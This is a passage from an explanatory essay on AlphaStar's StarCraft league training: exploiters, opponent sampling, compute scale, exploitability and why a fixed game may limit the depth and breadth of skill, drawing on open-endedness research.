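Each main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents, which provides the fast learning of ordinary self-play. These opponents include the agents for all three races, so the Protoss agent also plays the latest Terran and Zerg agents.

The 15% is reserved for past main agents that the current main agent can no longer beat and for past main exploiters. DI-engine's version first looks for a past exploiter that still beats the main agent too often, then for a past main agent that it has forgotten how to beat. If there is neither, the game becomes ordinary self-play, as it did in DeepMind's league, so a main agent with neither kind of opponent spends half its games on self-play.

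Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so two billion steps took roughly eleven hours. This agrees fairly well with the training record, in which a main agent's 40th copy appeared on day 20. At that rate, each main agent produced about 90 copies over 44 days. The three main agents together would account for fewer than a third of the league's almost 900 players, and most of the others must have been copies of exploiters.

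#### Main exploiters

Suppose the main Protoss agent has stopped scouting early because no agent in the league has attacked early for a week. A main exploiter starts from the imitation weights, so it can already play many human strategies. One is the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers next to the opponent's base in the first few minutes. The exploiter wins with the rush and practises it until it beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league.

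Because f_hard gives this copy a high weight, the main agent now plays it often and learns to scout for the cannons. Once the main agent wins 90% of these games, it almost never plays the copy. But the copy stays in the league, so if the main agent later stops scouting, its win rate against the copy drops and the two meet more often again.

The exploiter goes back to the imitation weights, since further training would mostly improve the cannon rush. A new start makes it more likely to find a different weakness, but it must begin again from roughly the level of a good amateur, against main agents that have been improving for weeks. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it can practise against older copies of the main agents, chosen with f_var.

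A main exploiter in effect searches for a best response to the main agents, so its results can give a lower bound on their exploitability. If one Protoss agent beats another in 70% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The value of a game between two players of the same race is 0 by symmetry, so the other agent's exploitability is at least 0.4. A failed exploiter doesn't give an upper bound, because the main agent may have a serious weakness that the exploiter did not find in four billion steps.

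It is hard to tell why the main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat both the main agent and the league. They suspect that an exploiter that explores freely from the imitation weights becomes less and less likely to find a strategy that works against strong opponents.

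Huang and colleagues therefore gave some exploiters a particular human strategy to follow, described by the same kind of summary *z* that AlphaStar's main agents received. These exploiters were of two kinds:

- *Exploitative* exploiters started from the main agent's latest weights and refined a strategy with which it already won often.
- *Explorative* exploiters started from the imitation weights and practised a strategy that the main agent could not yet carry out properly.

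Each of these exploiters kept its strategy until its next reset, which gave it time to learn the details. They were better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, so the main agents probably still had some weaknesses when AlphaStar's exploiters stopped winning. The decline in those exploiters' wins is fairly weak evidence that the main agents were close to the best possible play.

#### League exploiters

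A league exploiter has to beat every player in the league, not just the main agents. It can't rely on a quirk of one network, so if it succeeds, it has probably found a strategy that no player in the league can stop. It may still be easy to beat in some other way. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so training doesn't push a league exploiter to fix its weaknesses.

When a league exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league, there is a 25% chance that its own weights are reset. Vinyals and colleagues say that resets encourage diversity, but a league exploiter probably also needs long training to beat hundreds of different opponents. The 25% chance is a compromise between diversity and longer training.

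Exploiters were specialists, so they could be expected to appear in many cycles. Among the league's Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but that explains little of the difference. Cycles with an exploiter were about 15,000 times as common as cycles without one. If main agents made up just under a third of the players, groups of three with an exploiter were only about 40 times as common as groups without one.

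Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so training did not cycle through the same strategies, as it can in plain self-play. The exploiters gave the main agents varied, specialized opponents of a kind that plain self-play would not have kept.

### The scale of the league

The twelve agents trained for 44 days. Each used 32 third-generation TPUs, which are Google's chips for running neural networks. Half of these computed the agent's actions in its 16,000 simultaneous games, and the other half updated its weights. The games ran on about 150 ordinary 28-core processors per agent. A central coordinator kept the table of win rates, assigned opponents and reset the exploiters.

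Altogether, the training used 384 TPUs and ran 192,000 games at a time. A single TPU would have needed about 46 years to do the same work.

The scale matters because a new opponent is useful only if the main agents can play it often enough to learn from it while still practising against the old ones. *TStarBot-X* reported that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods did not succeed with orders of magnitude less computing power. Huang and colleagues changed the exploiters, added a new method for predicting the opponent's strategy, and used 64 GPUs and 2,400 simultaneous games per agent. A league can therefore run on less computing power, but perhaps not with DeepMind's original design.

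### The league behind the first exhibition matches

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019 came from an earlier, smaller league. That league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and all its agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map. New agents branched from existing ones, so they started with what those agents had learned.

In that league, each agent had its own objective, which could change during training. One might have to beat a single competitor, while another might have to beat a range of them and build more of a particular unit. The later league replaced these objectives with the three types of agent, each with a fixed role. It also started only from imitation agents, without any from earlier experiments.

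DeepMind also used different methods to choose which agents from each league played against people. For the exhibition matches, it drew agents from the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of agents that the others could exploit least. It drew them without replacement, so a professional faced a different agent in each game of a series. In the later tests, a single network played all the games for each race.

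An equilibrium of the league may not be an equilibrium of StarCraft. If a league contains only rock players and paper players, its equilibrium is to play paper every time. No one in the league can beat that strategy, but a scissors player from outside would beat it every game. The range of strategies in the league therefore limited the quality of the mixture used in the exhibition matches, and it also limits any measure of exploitability that relies on the league's own players.

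### What changed during training and what did not

A main agent's opponents changed throughout the 44 days as the current main agents improved, new exploiters joined the league, and PFSP adjusted how often the agent met each old player. Researchers call this kind of training an autocurriculum, in which the challenges get harder because the opponents are learning too. DeepMind therefore didn't have to schedule the increase in difficulty.

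The rules, the three races, their units and the set of maps stayed the same throughout training, and a win was always worth +1. The map, the opponent's race and any human strategy a main agent was given to follow could change from game to game, but they all came from fixed sets. This makes StarCraft a static environment in the sense used here.

The game changed slightly outside the league when Blizzard replaced some of the ladder's maps a few weeks before the final tests against people. DeepMind did not retrain the agents and entered them only on the four of the seven available maps that were also in the old set.

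## Theory: how far a fixed game can drive skill at that game

AlphaStar's league kept producing new opponents inside a game whose rules never changed. In theory, no such process can keep improving an agent at the game forever. Working out how soon the improvement ends is much harder, and researchers have done so only for small games.

### The minimax value

Take a two-player zero-sum game that is finite, meaning that only so many different games are possible. StarCraft qualifies if a time limit ends very long games, because it advances in separate steps and each step allows a finite number of orders. Let *v*(π₁, π₂) be the first player's average result when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. The minimax theorem then states that

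max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of *v*(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of *v*(π₁, π₂)] = *m*.

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second player picks a best response to it. On the right, the second player commits first. The order makes no difference, and *m* is the minimax value, or simply the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write a policy's exploitability as

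δ(π) = *m* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where *b*(π) is the best response to π.

No policy can guarantee more than *m*, because an opponent who plays an equilibrium policy will hold it to *m*. Exploitability therefore can't fall below zero, and once both players are at an equilibrium, reinforcement learning can't find a policy that does better against the opponent.

An agent that reaches an equilibrium may still drift away from it. Against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move earns 0 on average, so if noise in training shifts the agent towards rock, nothing corrects the shift. Whether self-play settles depends on the learning rule. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites a proof that self-play settles at an equilibrium under some rules when both players start alike and learn in the same way. These rules minimize "swap regret", which is how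 much a player would have gained by replacing one move with another throughout.

The limit also applies only to what a policy can guarantee. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) considers adding to a game the option of forcing a tie. If StarCraft had a button that ended any game in a draw, pressing it immediately would be an equilibrium strategy with zero exploitability, and it would take no skill. Players could still learn a great deal about beating opponents who didn't press it. That skill also has a maximum, because there is a best possible result against any given opponent, but an unexploitable agent could be far below it.

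### How far away the limit is

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can reach the limit of skill by choosing each move with a die roll. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) counts more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies in tic-tac-toe that behave differently, yet children learn to draw every game. So the number of strategies in a game is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

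A better guide is the game's range of skill, which is the length of the longest possible line of players in which each one beats everybody further back at least 75% of the time. *On Range of Skill*, by Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, showed that this number, though finite, is almost exponential in the size of the game tree when the tree is perfectly balanced. Self-play in such a game could keep producing players that beat all earlier ones for as long as anyone would want to run it.

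Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how close trained agents came to perfect play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he could set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points, enough to win roughly 95% of games against the weaker agent. The gains stopped at zero Elo, where the best agents matched MoHex.

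Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. Near-perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If training time kept growing at the same rate, a 13 × 13 board would take 7⁴ = 2,401 times as long, or about 300 days, and a 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years. These figures go far beyond Jones's data and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but they illustrate how a game can have a definite limit on skill that is too far away to matter in practice. Go and StarCraft may well be like this, with the limit far above the best human play.

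### Opponents as part of the environment

The main reply to the argument that a fixed game limits skill is that an agent's environment includes its opponents, who are learning too. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player learns to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, makes the rules hardly longer, but people have been studying the resulting game for thousands of years.

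Leibo and colleagues worried that researchers who want more capable agents have to keep building new environments for them, which is about as laborious as designing video games. They call this the "problem problem". An autocurriculum, like the one in AlphaStar's league, might supply some of the new challenges. They define a challenge as any change that makes some policies more valuable relative to others. When a StarCraft opponent switches from ground units to air units, for example, the agent's old army loses value. The agent then has to learn which strategy to use instead and how to carry it out, click by click. It explores because its usual play has stopped working, which they call "exploration by exploitation".

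In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) make the bolder claim that self-play can produce behavior "far more complex than the environment itself". They trained agents with four-legged and humanoid bodies in four simple physical contests. In one, Sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also received small rewards for basics such as standing up, and after that they were rewarded only for the result of the contest.

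The agents learned skills that nobody had rewarded directly. Humanoids charged head-first, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to feint left and right before shooting. Agents that kept the extra rewards throughout training did worse. In Sumo, they mostly learned to stand up and move to the middle, and they lost to the agents trained on match results. This is good evidence that the competition produced these skills.

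It is weaker evidence about complexity, which Bansal and colleagues don't measure. Their environments have simple rules, but the simulated physics and a humanoid with 17 powered joints allow many behaviors. *Neural MMO* (2019), a paper on training many agents in one large shared world, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". That seems right. Competition in rock-paper-scissors, for example, will never produce a feint, however well the agents learn, because the game has no action that could serve as one.

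Competition alone did not supply much variety. When the ball always started in the same place, the kicker learned a policy that worked only for that position, so Bansal and colleagues had to vary the position themselves. They did find some transfer when they put a Sumo agent alone in wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a fixed game limits the range of skills an agent learns, since Sumo already consisted mostly of staying upright while being pushed.

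### Where the sequence of challenges ends

When the opponent's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes an ordinary single-player environment, because the opponent's moves are just part of how the environment responds. Self-play moves the agent through a long series of these environments, each with a different opponent. The rules allowed every one of those opponents' policies from the start of training, so an autocurriculum puts the possible challenges in a useful order but doesn't add new ones.

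The series also ends once the agent plays an equilibrium policy. Training against a new opponent can then teach the agent to beat that opponent by more, but it can't make the agent harder to beat.

Leibo and colleagues accept much of this. They expect an autocurriculum to approach a Nash equilibrium in games with few strategies. But chess and Go have a finite yet extremely large number of strategies, and in those games self-play seems to them to keep producing innovations. One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human experts use and later dropped some of them in favor of new ones. A program far below the limit would be expected to do this, so the example is compatible with there being a limit.

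They also ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." Their main reason is that the challenges may repeat in a cycle, so that agents learn, forget and relearn the same things. They suggest that humans avoid this through a long cultural memory. The frozen copies in AlphaStar's league serve a similar purpose in StarCraft. But the problem problem is mostly about breadth, and even an agent that remembered every StarCraft strategy ever tried would know only how to play StarCraft.

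### Ratings and cycles

For skill, then, a lot depends on how much of a game consists of circles. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game split into two parts. If φ(*A*, *B*) is agent *A*'s average result against agent *B*, then

φ(*A*, *B*) = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*) + *c*(*A*, *B*).

Here *f* is a rating, equal to the agent's average result against all agents, and *c* is a cyclic part that averages zero for each agent. Suppose that, among three agents, A averages +0.7 against B, B averages +0.7 against C, and C averages +0.1 against A. Each agent scores 0 against itself, so A's rating is (0 + 0.7 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.2. B's rating is 0 and C's is −0.2.

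| Match | Average result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B against C | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Suppose self-play has reached A. Only C beats A, so the next version is C, whose rating is 0.4 lower. B comes next, and then A again. Every version beats the one before it, but one step in three makes the agent much worse on average.

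If the game had no cyclic part, training against any fixed opponent would eventually lead to the best agent. But real win rates can't exceed 100%, so an agent learns little from an opponent it already beats almost every time. Self-play keeps the opponent as strong as the agent, so it suits games where ratings predict the results.

A large cyclic part doesn't prove that any agents beat each other in a circle. If the cyclic part in the table were 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would beat B by 0.5, B would beat C by 0.5, and A would beat C by 0.1. The agents would clearly rank A, B, C, even though A's margin over C isn't the sum of the other two margins. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that real games are often like this, and prove that Elo ratings fail to recover the ranking in some very simple cases.

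When agents really do beat one another in a circle, there may be no best single agent, so Balduzzi and colleagues train a growing population. They tested three ways of doing this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by putting more coins there. All three methods beat the final agent from self-play. But the collection of every agent that self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of the three, so much of the benefit in Blotto may have come from keeping old agents.

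### Why the middle of a game needs more opponents than the top

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy share a shape, which they compare to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of different styles at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies are bad enough to lose to almost everything. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles, each with its own counters. It narrows again near the highest skill levels because strong players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

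"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle can be enormous. Suppose two players can each send *n* bits of information through harmless moves before the result is decided. Then there can be 2ⁿ strategies that begin by exchanging identity numbers, look up in a table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any set of results, including a circle of all 2ⁿ strategies in which each beats the next. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which gives 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. The paper's figure for ten minutes of StarCraft is 36,000 bits, which assumes 60 actions a second. At one bit per 45-millisecond step, it would be about 13,000 bits, which still gives far too many strategies to search.

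Nobody would play these strategies, since they lose on purpose half the time. The proof therefore shows that huge circles exist in the game, but not whether an agent trying to win would encounter them.

The consequence for training is clearest in a simplified game where each style belongs to a level and beats every style on lower levels. Suppose a middle level has 50 styles and the top level has two. An agent that beats a population of ten middle styles may just be another middle style, so training can cycle among them indefinitely. If the population contains all 50, an agent that beats them all must be on a higher level. Near the top, two opponents are enough. Czarnecki and colleagues see AlphaStar's exploiters as an attempt to cover the styles around the main agents' current level. They also point out that imitating humans starts an agent at a higher level, where it should need fewer opponents.

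"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested for the spinning-top shape in eight small board games, including Connect Four and 4 × 4 Go, using roughly 1,000 search programs of varying strength for each. It then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among the same programs. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, nearly all populations reached the best program.

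StarCraft was the ninth game in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops". The paper includes no new StarCraft experiments, but it reports the same spinning-top shape in the table of results among the 900 agents in AlphaStar's final league. It acknowledges that this describes the agents AlphaStar's training produced and not necessarily StarCraft itself. For instance, the narrow bottom probably appears because every later agent trained to beat the earliest ones, which never trained to defend themselves. The wide middle appears as exploiters join the league. The league's design could have produced much of the shape, so citing this result as independent proof that StarCraft needed a league would be circular.

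Evidence from human play is more independent. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports a spinning-top shape in human chess games from every year it covers, with the widest part at ratings between 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Both players see the whole board in those games and in all of the small board games. Czarnecki and colleagues also looked at Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with hidden cards, and the top did not seem to narrow there. It did not seem to narrow in Blotto either, where the best players have to be unpredictable. StarCraft also has hidden information, and its strongest players may still need to mix several strategies. If so, an agent would need varied opponents at every skill level. The theory gives good reason to use a diverse league at middling skill, but the claim that diversity matters less near the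 top is much weaker for StarCraft.

### Three reasons a training curve goes flat

An agent's rating may stop rising because the agent is already close to optimal play, because its training method is stuck, or because its network or computing budget is too small. These causes look identical on a graph of rating against time.

In Connect Four, AlphaZero agents stopped gaining from larger networks because they were already close to optimal play. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained agents with networks of many sizes and found that larger networks got higher ratings until the ratings levelled off. Because Connect Four is solved, they could then test the agents against a program that plays perfectly. The agents at that level were within 10 Elo points of the program.

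The smaller networks also stopped improving during training, but at lower ratings. Doubling the size of a network produced an agent that won about 65% of its games against the smaller one, so network size limited these agents' skill. Two small networks can even reach an equilibrium with each other that is not an equilibrium of the full game. Neither can gain by changing its weights, but a larger network might beat both. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) interprets the equilibrium between two neural networks as the solution of a game between players of limited capacity.

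In Oware, a board game about capturing seeds, and in checkers, larger networks improved the agents up to a point and then made them worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that the largest networks had become better at judging late-game positions, which come up unusually often in these two games, but worse at judging the early positions that matter more. When they changed other training settings for Oware, the agents reached higher ratings, so the decline had come from the training method rather than from a ceiling on skill in the game.

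Without a perfect player to compare against, one can estimate an agent's exploitability by training a new opponent, an exploiter, against a frozen copy of it. Timbers and colleagues checked this approach on Leduc poker, which is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. A standard actor–critic method did so badly that after 100,000 games its agent was slightly more exploitable than one that played at random (4.78 against 4.74, summed over both players). The exploiter found 93% of this exploitability. In chess, exploitability is too blunt a measure, because a strong program with one losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needs before it starts winning.

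| Reason for the plateau | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Optimal play is near | A perfect player, where one exists, gains almost nothing against the agent. New opponents fail to exploit it, even with larger networks and long training. |
| The method is stuck | With the same network and computing budget, different opponents, exploration or training settings give a stronger agent. |
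| The network or computing budget is too small | The same method gives a stronger agent with a larger network or more training games. |

StarCraft has no perfect player to test an agent against. If an exploiter consistently beats the agent, or a larger network improves on it, then the agent had not reached the limit of the game. Failed attempts to beat or improve on the agent, like those of AlphaStar's later exploiters, don't prove that it had reached that limit.

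## Theory: why a fixed environment limits the range of skills

A StarCraft agent could keep improving for as long as anyone trained it and still be unable to play chess. Its rating and exploitability would not show this, because both are measured in StarCraft games. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) compares agents by breadth, using a set of tasks and a minimum standard of performance. Agent A is more general than agent B if A meets the standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task where B meets it.

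Suppose the tasks are StarCraft, chess and driving. An agent that matches AlphaStar at StarCraft and also plays decent chess is more general than AlphaStar. An agent that drives and plays chess but can't play StarCraft doesn't count as more general, because it does worse on the one task AlphaStar can do. If every task were instead a different StarCraft map, an agent could become more general just by getting better at StarCraft, so the limit on breadth applies only to tasks outside the game.

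### What a simulator can contain

Jiang and colleagues call an environment static if its "factors of variation form a constant set throughout the course of training". The simplest example is an Atari game that starts the same way every time. NetHack, a dungeon game, is also static, because its layout changes between episodes only within limits that its designers set in advance. StarCraft is static too. AlphaStar's pool of opponents grew, but the game's rules allowed all of their policies from the start.

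Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent has nothing more to learn from a fixed challenge it can already solve. Jiang (2023) argues in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that learning likewise ends when an agent masters a set of simulated environments. This argument explains little about StarCraft, because no agent is known to have mastered the game.

Their comparison between a simulator and a dataset is more useful here. A dataset contains a fixed collection of examples. A simulator produces new games on demand, but its rules fix which games are possible. Leaving hidden information aside, the probability of a particular StarCraft game τ is

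P(τ) = p(*s*₀) × Πₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) σ(*b*ₜ | *s*ₜ) T(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ),

where *s*₀ is the starting position, π is the agent's policy, σ is the opponent's, *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are their actions, and T is the game's rules. Training changes π, and the league changes σ, but T stays the same. If the rules make an event impossible, one factor is zero and so is the whole product, whatever the players do. A one-against-one game never contains a third player, for example, so no amount of training in it includes the experience of forming an alliance.

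Many exploration methods in reinforcement learning push an agent towards unfamiliar situations. Jiang and colleagues classify all of them, when used inside one simulator, as prioritized sampling, because they change how often the agent meets each available experience but don't add to the set. PFSP, the league's rule for choosing opponents, also fits this description.

A simulator is much better than recorded games for building skill at one game. Imitating recordings was not enough for AlphaStar to reach Grandmaster, and it also needed millions of new games in the simulator. A simulator may well be worse for building a broad range of skills, because it usually covers one subject, while text from the web covers a huge number. Jiang and colleagues observed that large static datasets had already produced models that generalize well, but they knew of no reinforcement learning result in which performance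 on new tasks improved as predictably with more training data.

A bigger game world wouldn't necessarily help. They point out that even an agent that could do anything in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in an open world, couldn't be trusted to drive a car.

### When an agent reproduces its own data

A reinforcement learning agent's behavior determines the data it trains on, and training on those data determines its behavior. The two can lock together. Jiang and colleagues describe this state with an equation from research on "performative prediction", the study of models that affect the data they later learn from:

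θ⋆ = arg min over θ of E[*L*(*Z*, θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ⋆).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *L* is the loss, and *D*(θ⋆) is the data that a model with weights θ⋆ generates. The equation holds when θ⋆ is already the best set of weights for that data. Retraining then gives the same weights, which generate the same data, so θ⋆ is called a fixed point.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a virtual assistant that shops online. Suppose it saves its owner 10% on average at Amazon and would save 15% at another shop, but after one bad visit it estimates that the other shop saves only 5%. The assistant then always chooses Amazon. All its new data come from there and confirm the 10%, so it never corrects its estimate for the other shop.

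The StarCraft agent that gives up on air units before learning to control them is in a similar position. Exploration or a league that keeps producing new opponents can get an agent out of a bad fixed point. But the best possible policy for an environment is also a fixed point, as Jiang and colleagues note, and better exploration of the same environment can't improve on it. To keep learning, an agent that has reached this policy needs data from outside that environment.

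An agent can avoid fixed points in training and still not learn a broad range of skills. For example, simple self-play that cycles through rock, paper and scissors never reaches a fixed point, so its data keep changing, but the agent learns nothing beyond those three moves.

### Policies that earn the same reward

A more elementary argument for the limit on breadth needs only the definition of expected reward. For a policy π, this is

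J(π) = Στ P(τ | π) R(τ),

which adds up the reward R of every possible game, weighted by how likely the game is when the agent follows π.

Two policies could choose every action with the same probability in every situation StarCraft can produce, yet one could play chess like a grandmaster while the other moved at random. Against any opponent, each possible StarCraft game has the same probability under both policies, so their win and loss rates are the same, and so is J. A training method that selects policies by their StarCraft results therefore does not favor the one that can play chess.

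The two policies can differ even within StarCraft. J depends only on the situations the agent gets into, so a policy can play badly in all others without lowering J. If every league game ended within twenty minutes, no reward would depend on how well an agent plays after forty. Exploiters help with this problem by forcing the main agents into positions they would otherwise avoid, but they can't give those agents practice on maps outside the training set, such as those Blizzard introduced in 2019.

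Training a network only to win at StarCraft creates no pressure to become good at anything else. It may even create slight pressure against other skills, because a network has a limited number of weights, and any it used only for chess could have improved its StarCraft play instead.

However, the argument doesn't rule out broad skills arising as a by-product of training. Many policies earn the same reward, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the network design and the learning algorithm. Perhaps the easiest way for a network to play StarCraft well is to develop a general method for planning several steps ahead. That method might also work in other tasks, although training didn't reward the network for that. As a modest example, the Sumo agents of Bansal and colleagues stayed upright in wind they had never encountered in training. Experiments are needed to find out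 how often this happens and how widely such skills transfer.

In practice, AlphaStar also cannot process a chessboard, because its network takes in StarCraft units and puts out StarCraft orders. Researchers would have to attach new input and output components and train them. They could then test whether AlphaStar's old weights made the new task faster to learn, which would count as transfer. Jiang and colleagues list connecting one agent to ever more kinds of tasks among the open questions for their own approach.

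### Open-ended but narrow

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines "open-ended" precisely, in a way that allows an agent to be both open-ended and narrow. DeepMind's description of self-play as "open-ended" is therefore compatible with AlphaStar being narrow.

Their definition concerns a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. For AlphaStar, the artifacts could be the successive versions of a main agent, and the observer a professional player who predicts their moves. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after studying the artifacts up to *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it has two properties:

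- *Novelty*: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict.
- *Learnability*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Studying more of the sequence always improves the prediction.

With invented numbers, the professional's errors might look like this:

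| Studied the agents up to | Error on the day-20 agent | Error on the day-30 agent | Error on the day-40 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Day 20 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Day 30 | – | – | 0.3 |

Novelty means that the errors rise along each row, and learnability means that they fall down each column. A television showing random noise fails the definition because it stops being novel once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, since the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

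Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players. Its moves surprised experts, who improved by studying them, but it kept finding policies that beat those experts. They also count self-play systems for several other games, including AlphaStar, as open-ended. But their evidence that people can learn from such systems' play is about Go, and they cite AlphaStar only for how well it plays, so the case for calling AlphaStar open-ended is weaker.

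They also call AlphaGo's intelligence narrow. Self-play of this kind can't by itself produce discoveries that combine ideas from different fields or require acting in many different settings. A game's rules make the search for new strategies manageable by excluding almost everything else.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows the Nash equilibrium strategy for Go and watches only how often AlphaZero's successive policies beat that strategy. The oracle never finds any of the policies novel. An average player does find them novel, but at some point can no longer learn from such unusual play, so the system stops being open-ended for that player.

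A finite game cannot stay open-ended forever for any observer, at least if the agents use deterministic policies. Novelty requires the prediction error of an observer who has stopped learning to keep rising, but a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so that error has a maximum. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling some systems open-ended up to a time limit. They put the limit at about a month for AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of variations of simulated 3D tasks.

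They say the foundation models of the time, which are large models trained on broad data such as web text, are not open-ended, because the dataset is fixed and an observer who can model it will eventually find nothing new. But StarCraft's rules are also fixed, and a strong enough observer would find nothing new in AlphaStar. They reach different conclusions partly because they judge game-playing systems by what surprises humans and foundation models by what would surprise an observer who can model the whole dataset. They acknowledge that a person with an ordinary memory might find a foundation model open-ended.

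Novelty and breadth do not always occur together. AlphaGo kept surprising experts in one game, while foundation models could do a wide range of tasks without being open-ended on this definition. Deciding whether AlphaStar counts as open-ended therefore tells us little about the range of its skills.

### Putting every environment into one

A simple objection to blaming the fixed environment is that all possible environments could be combined into a single universal one that never changes. Jiang and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could do this by giving each environment a number and making that number part of the state.

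A program could start each episode by choosing StarCraft, chess or a driving simulator from a list that never changes. It would be a static environment by their definition, yet an agent trained in it could learn all three. An environment can therefore be fixed without being narrow. Its breadth depends on which situations it contains and how often the agent meets them.

"How often" matters because the agent's expected reward in the combined environment is a weighted average:

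J(π) = Σₖ *p*ₖ Jₖ(π),

where *p*ₖ is the share of episodes spent on task *k*. If chess makes up 0.1% of episodes, going from drawing every chess game to winning every one raises J by only 0.001. The equal-reward argument no longer applies, since the chess player now does earn more. But a small improvement at StarCraft could easily be worth more than learning chess from scratch.

Jiang and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. They prefer to speak of many environments because that emphasizes the problem's modularity, meaning that it divides into separate parts, and lets a method exploit it. They propose an outer search for new environments, guided by the agent's current abilities, which picks the environment *m* that maximizes

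C(*m*, π) + α Σᵢ Δ(*m*, *m*ᵢ) − Σₖ αₖ Δ′(*m*, *n*ₖ).

C measures how much the agent could learn from *m*. It should be high if the agent doesn't yet fully succeed there, can improve quickly, and won't learn habits that conflict with what works elsewhere. The middle term rewards distance from the environments *m*ᵢ the search has already found. The last term penalizes distance from a set of example tasks *n*ₖ people care about, and the α's weight these considerations.

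A search guided only by learning potential, C, could keep choosing StarCraft, because an agent might have more to learn from the game for a very long time. The search would need the other two terms to move on to other environments. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know how to build such a search. They expect that a program that generates environments would at first produce mostly code that doesn't run, and then mostly tasks that nobody wants done.

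### The case for a single rich environment

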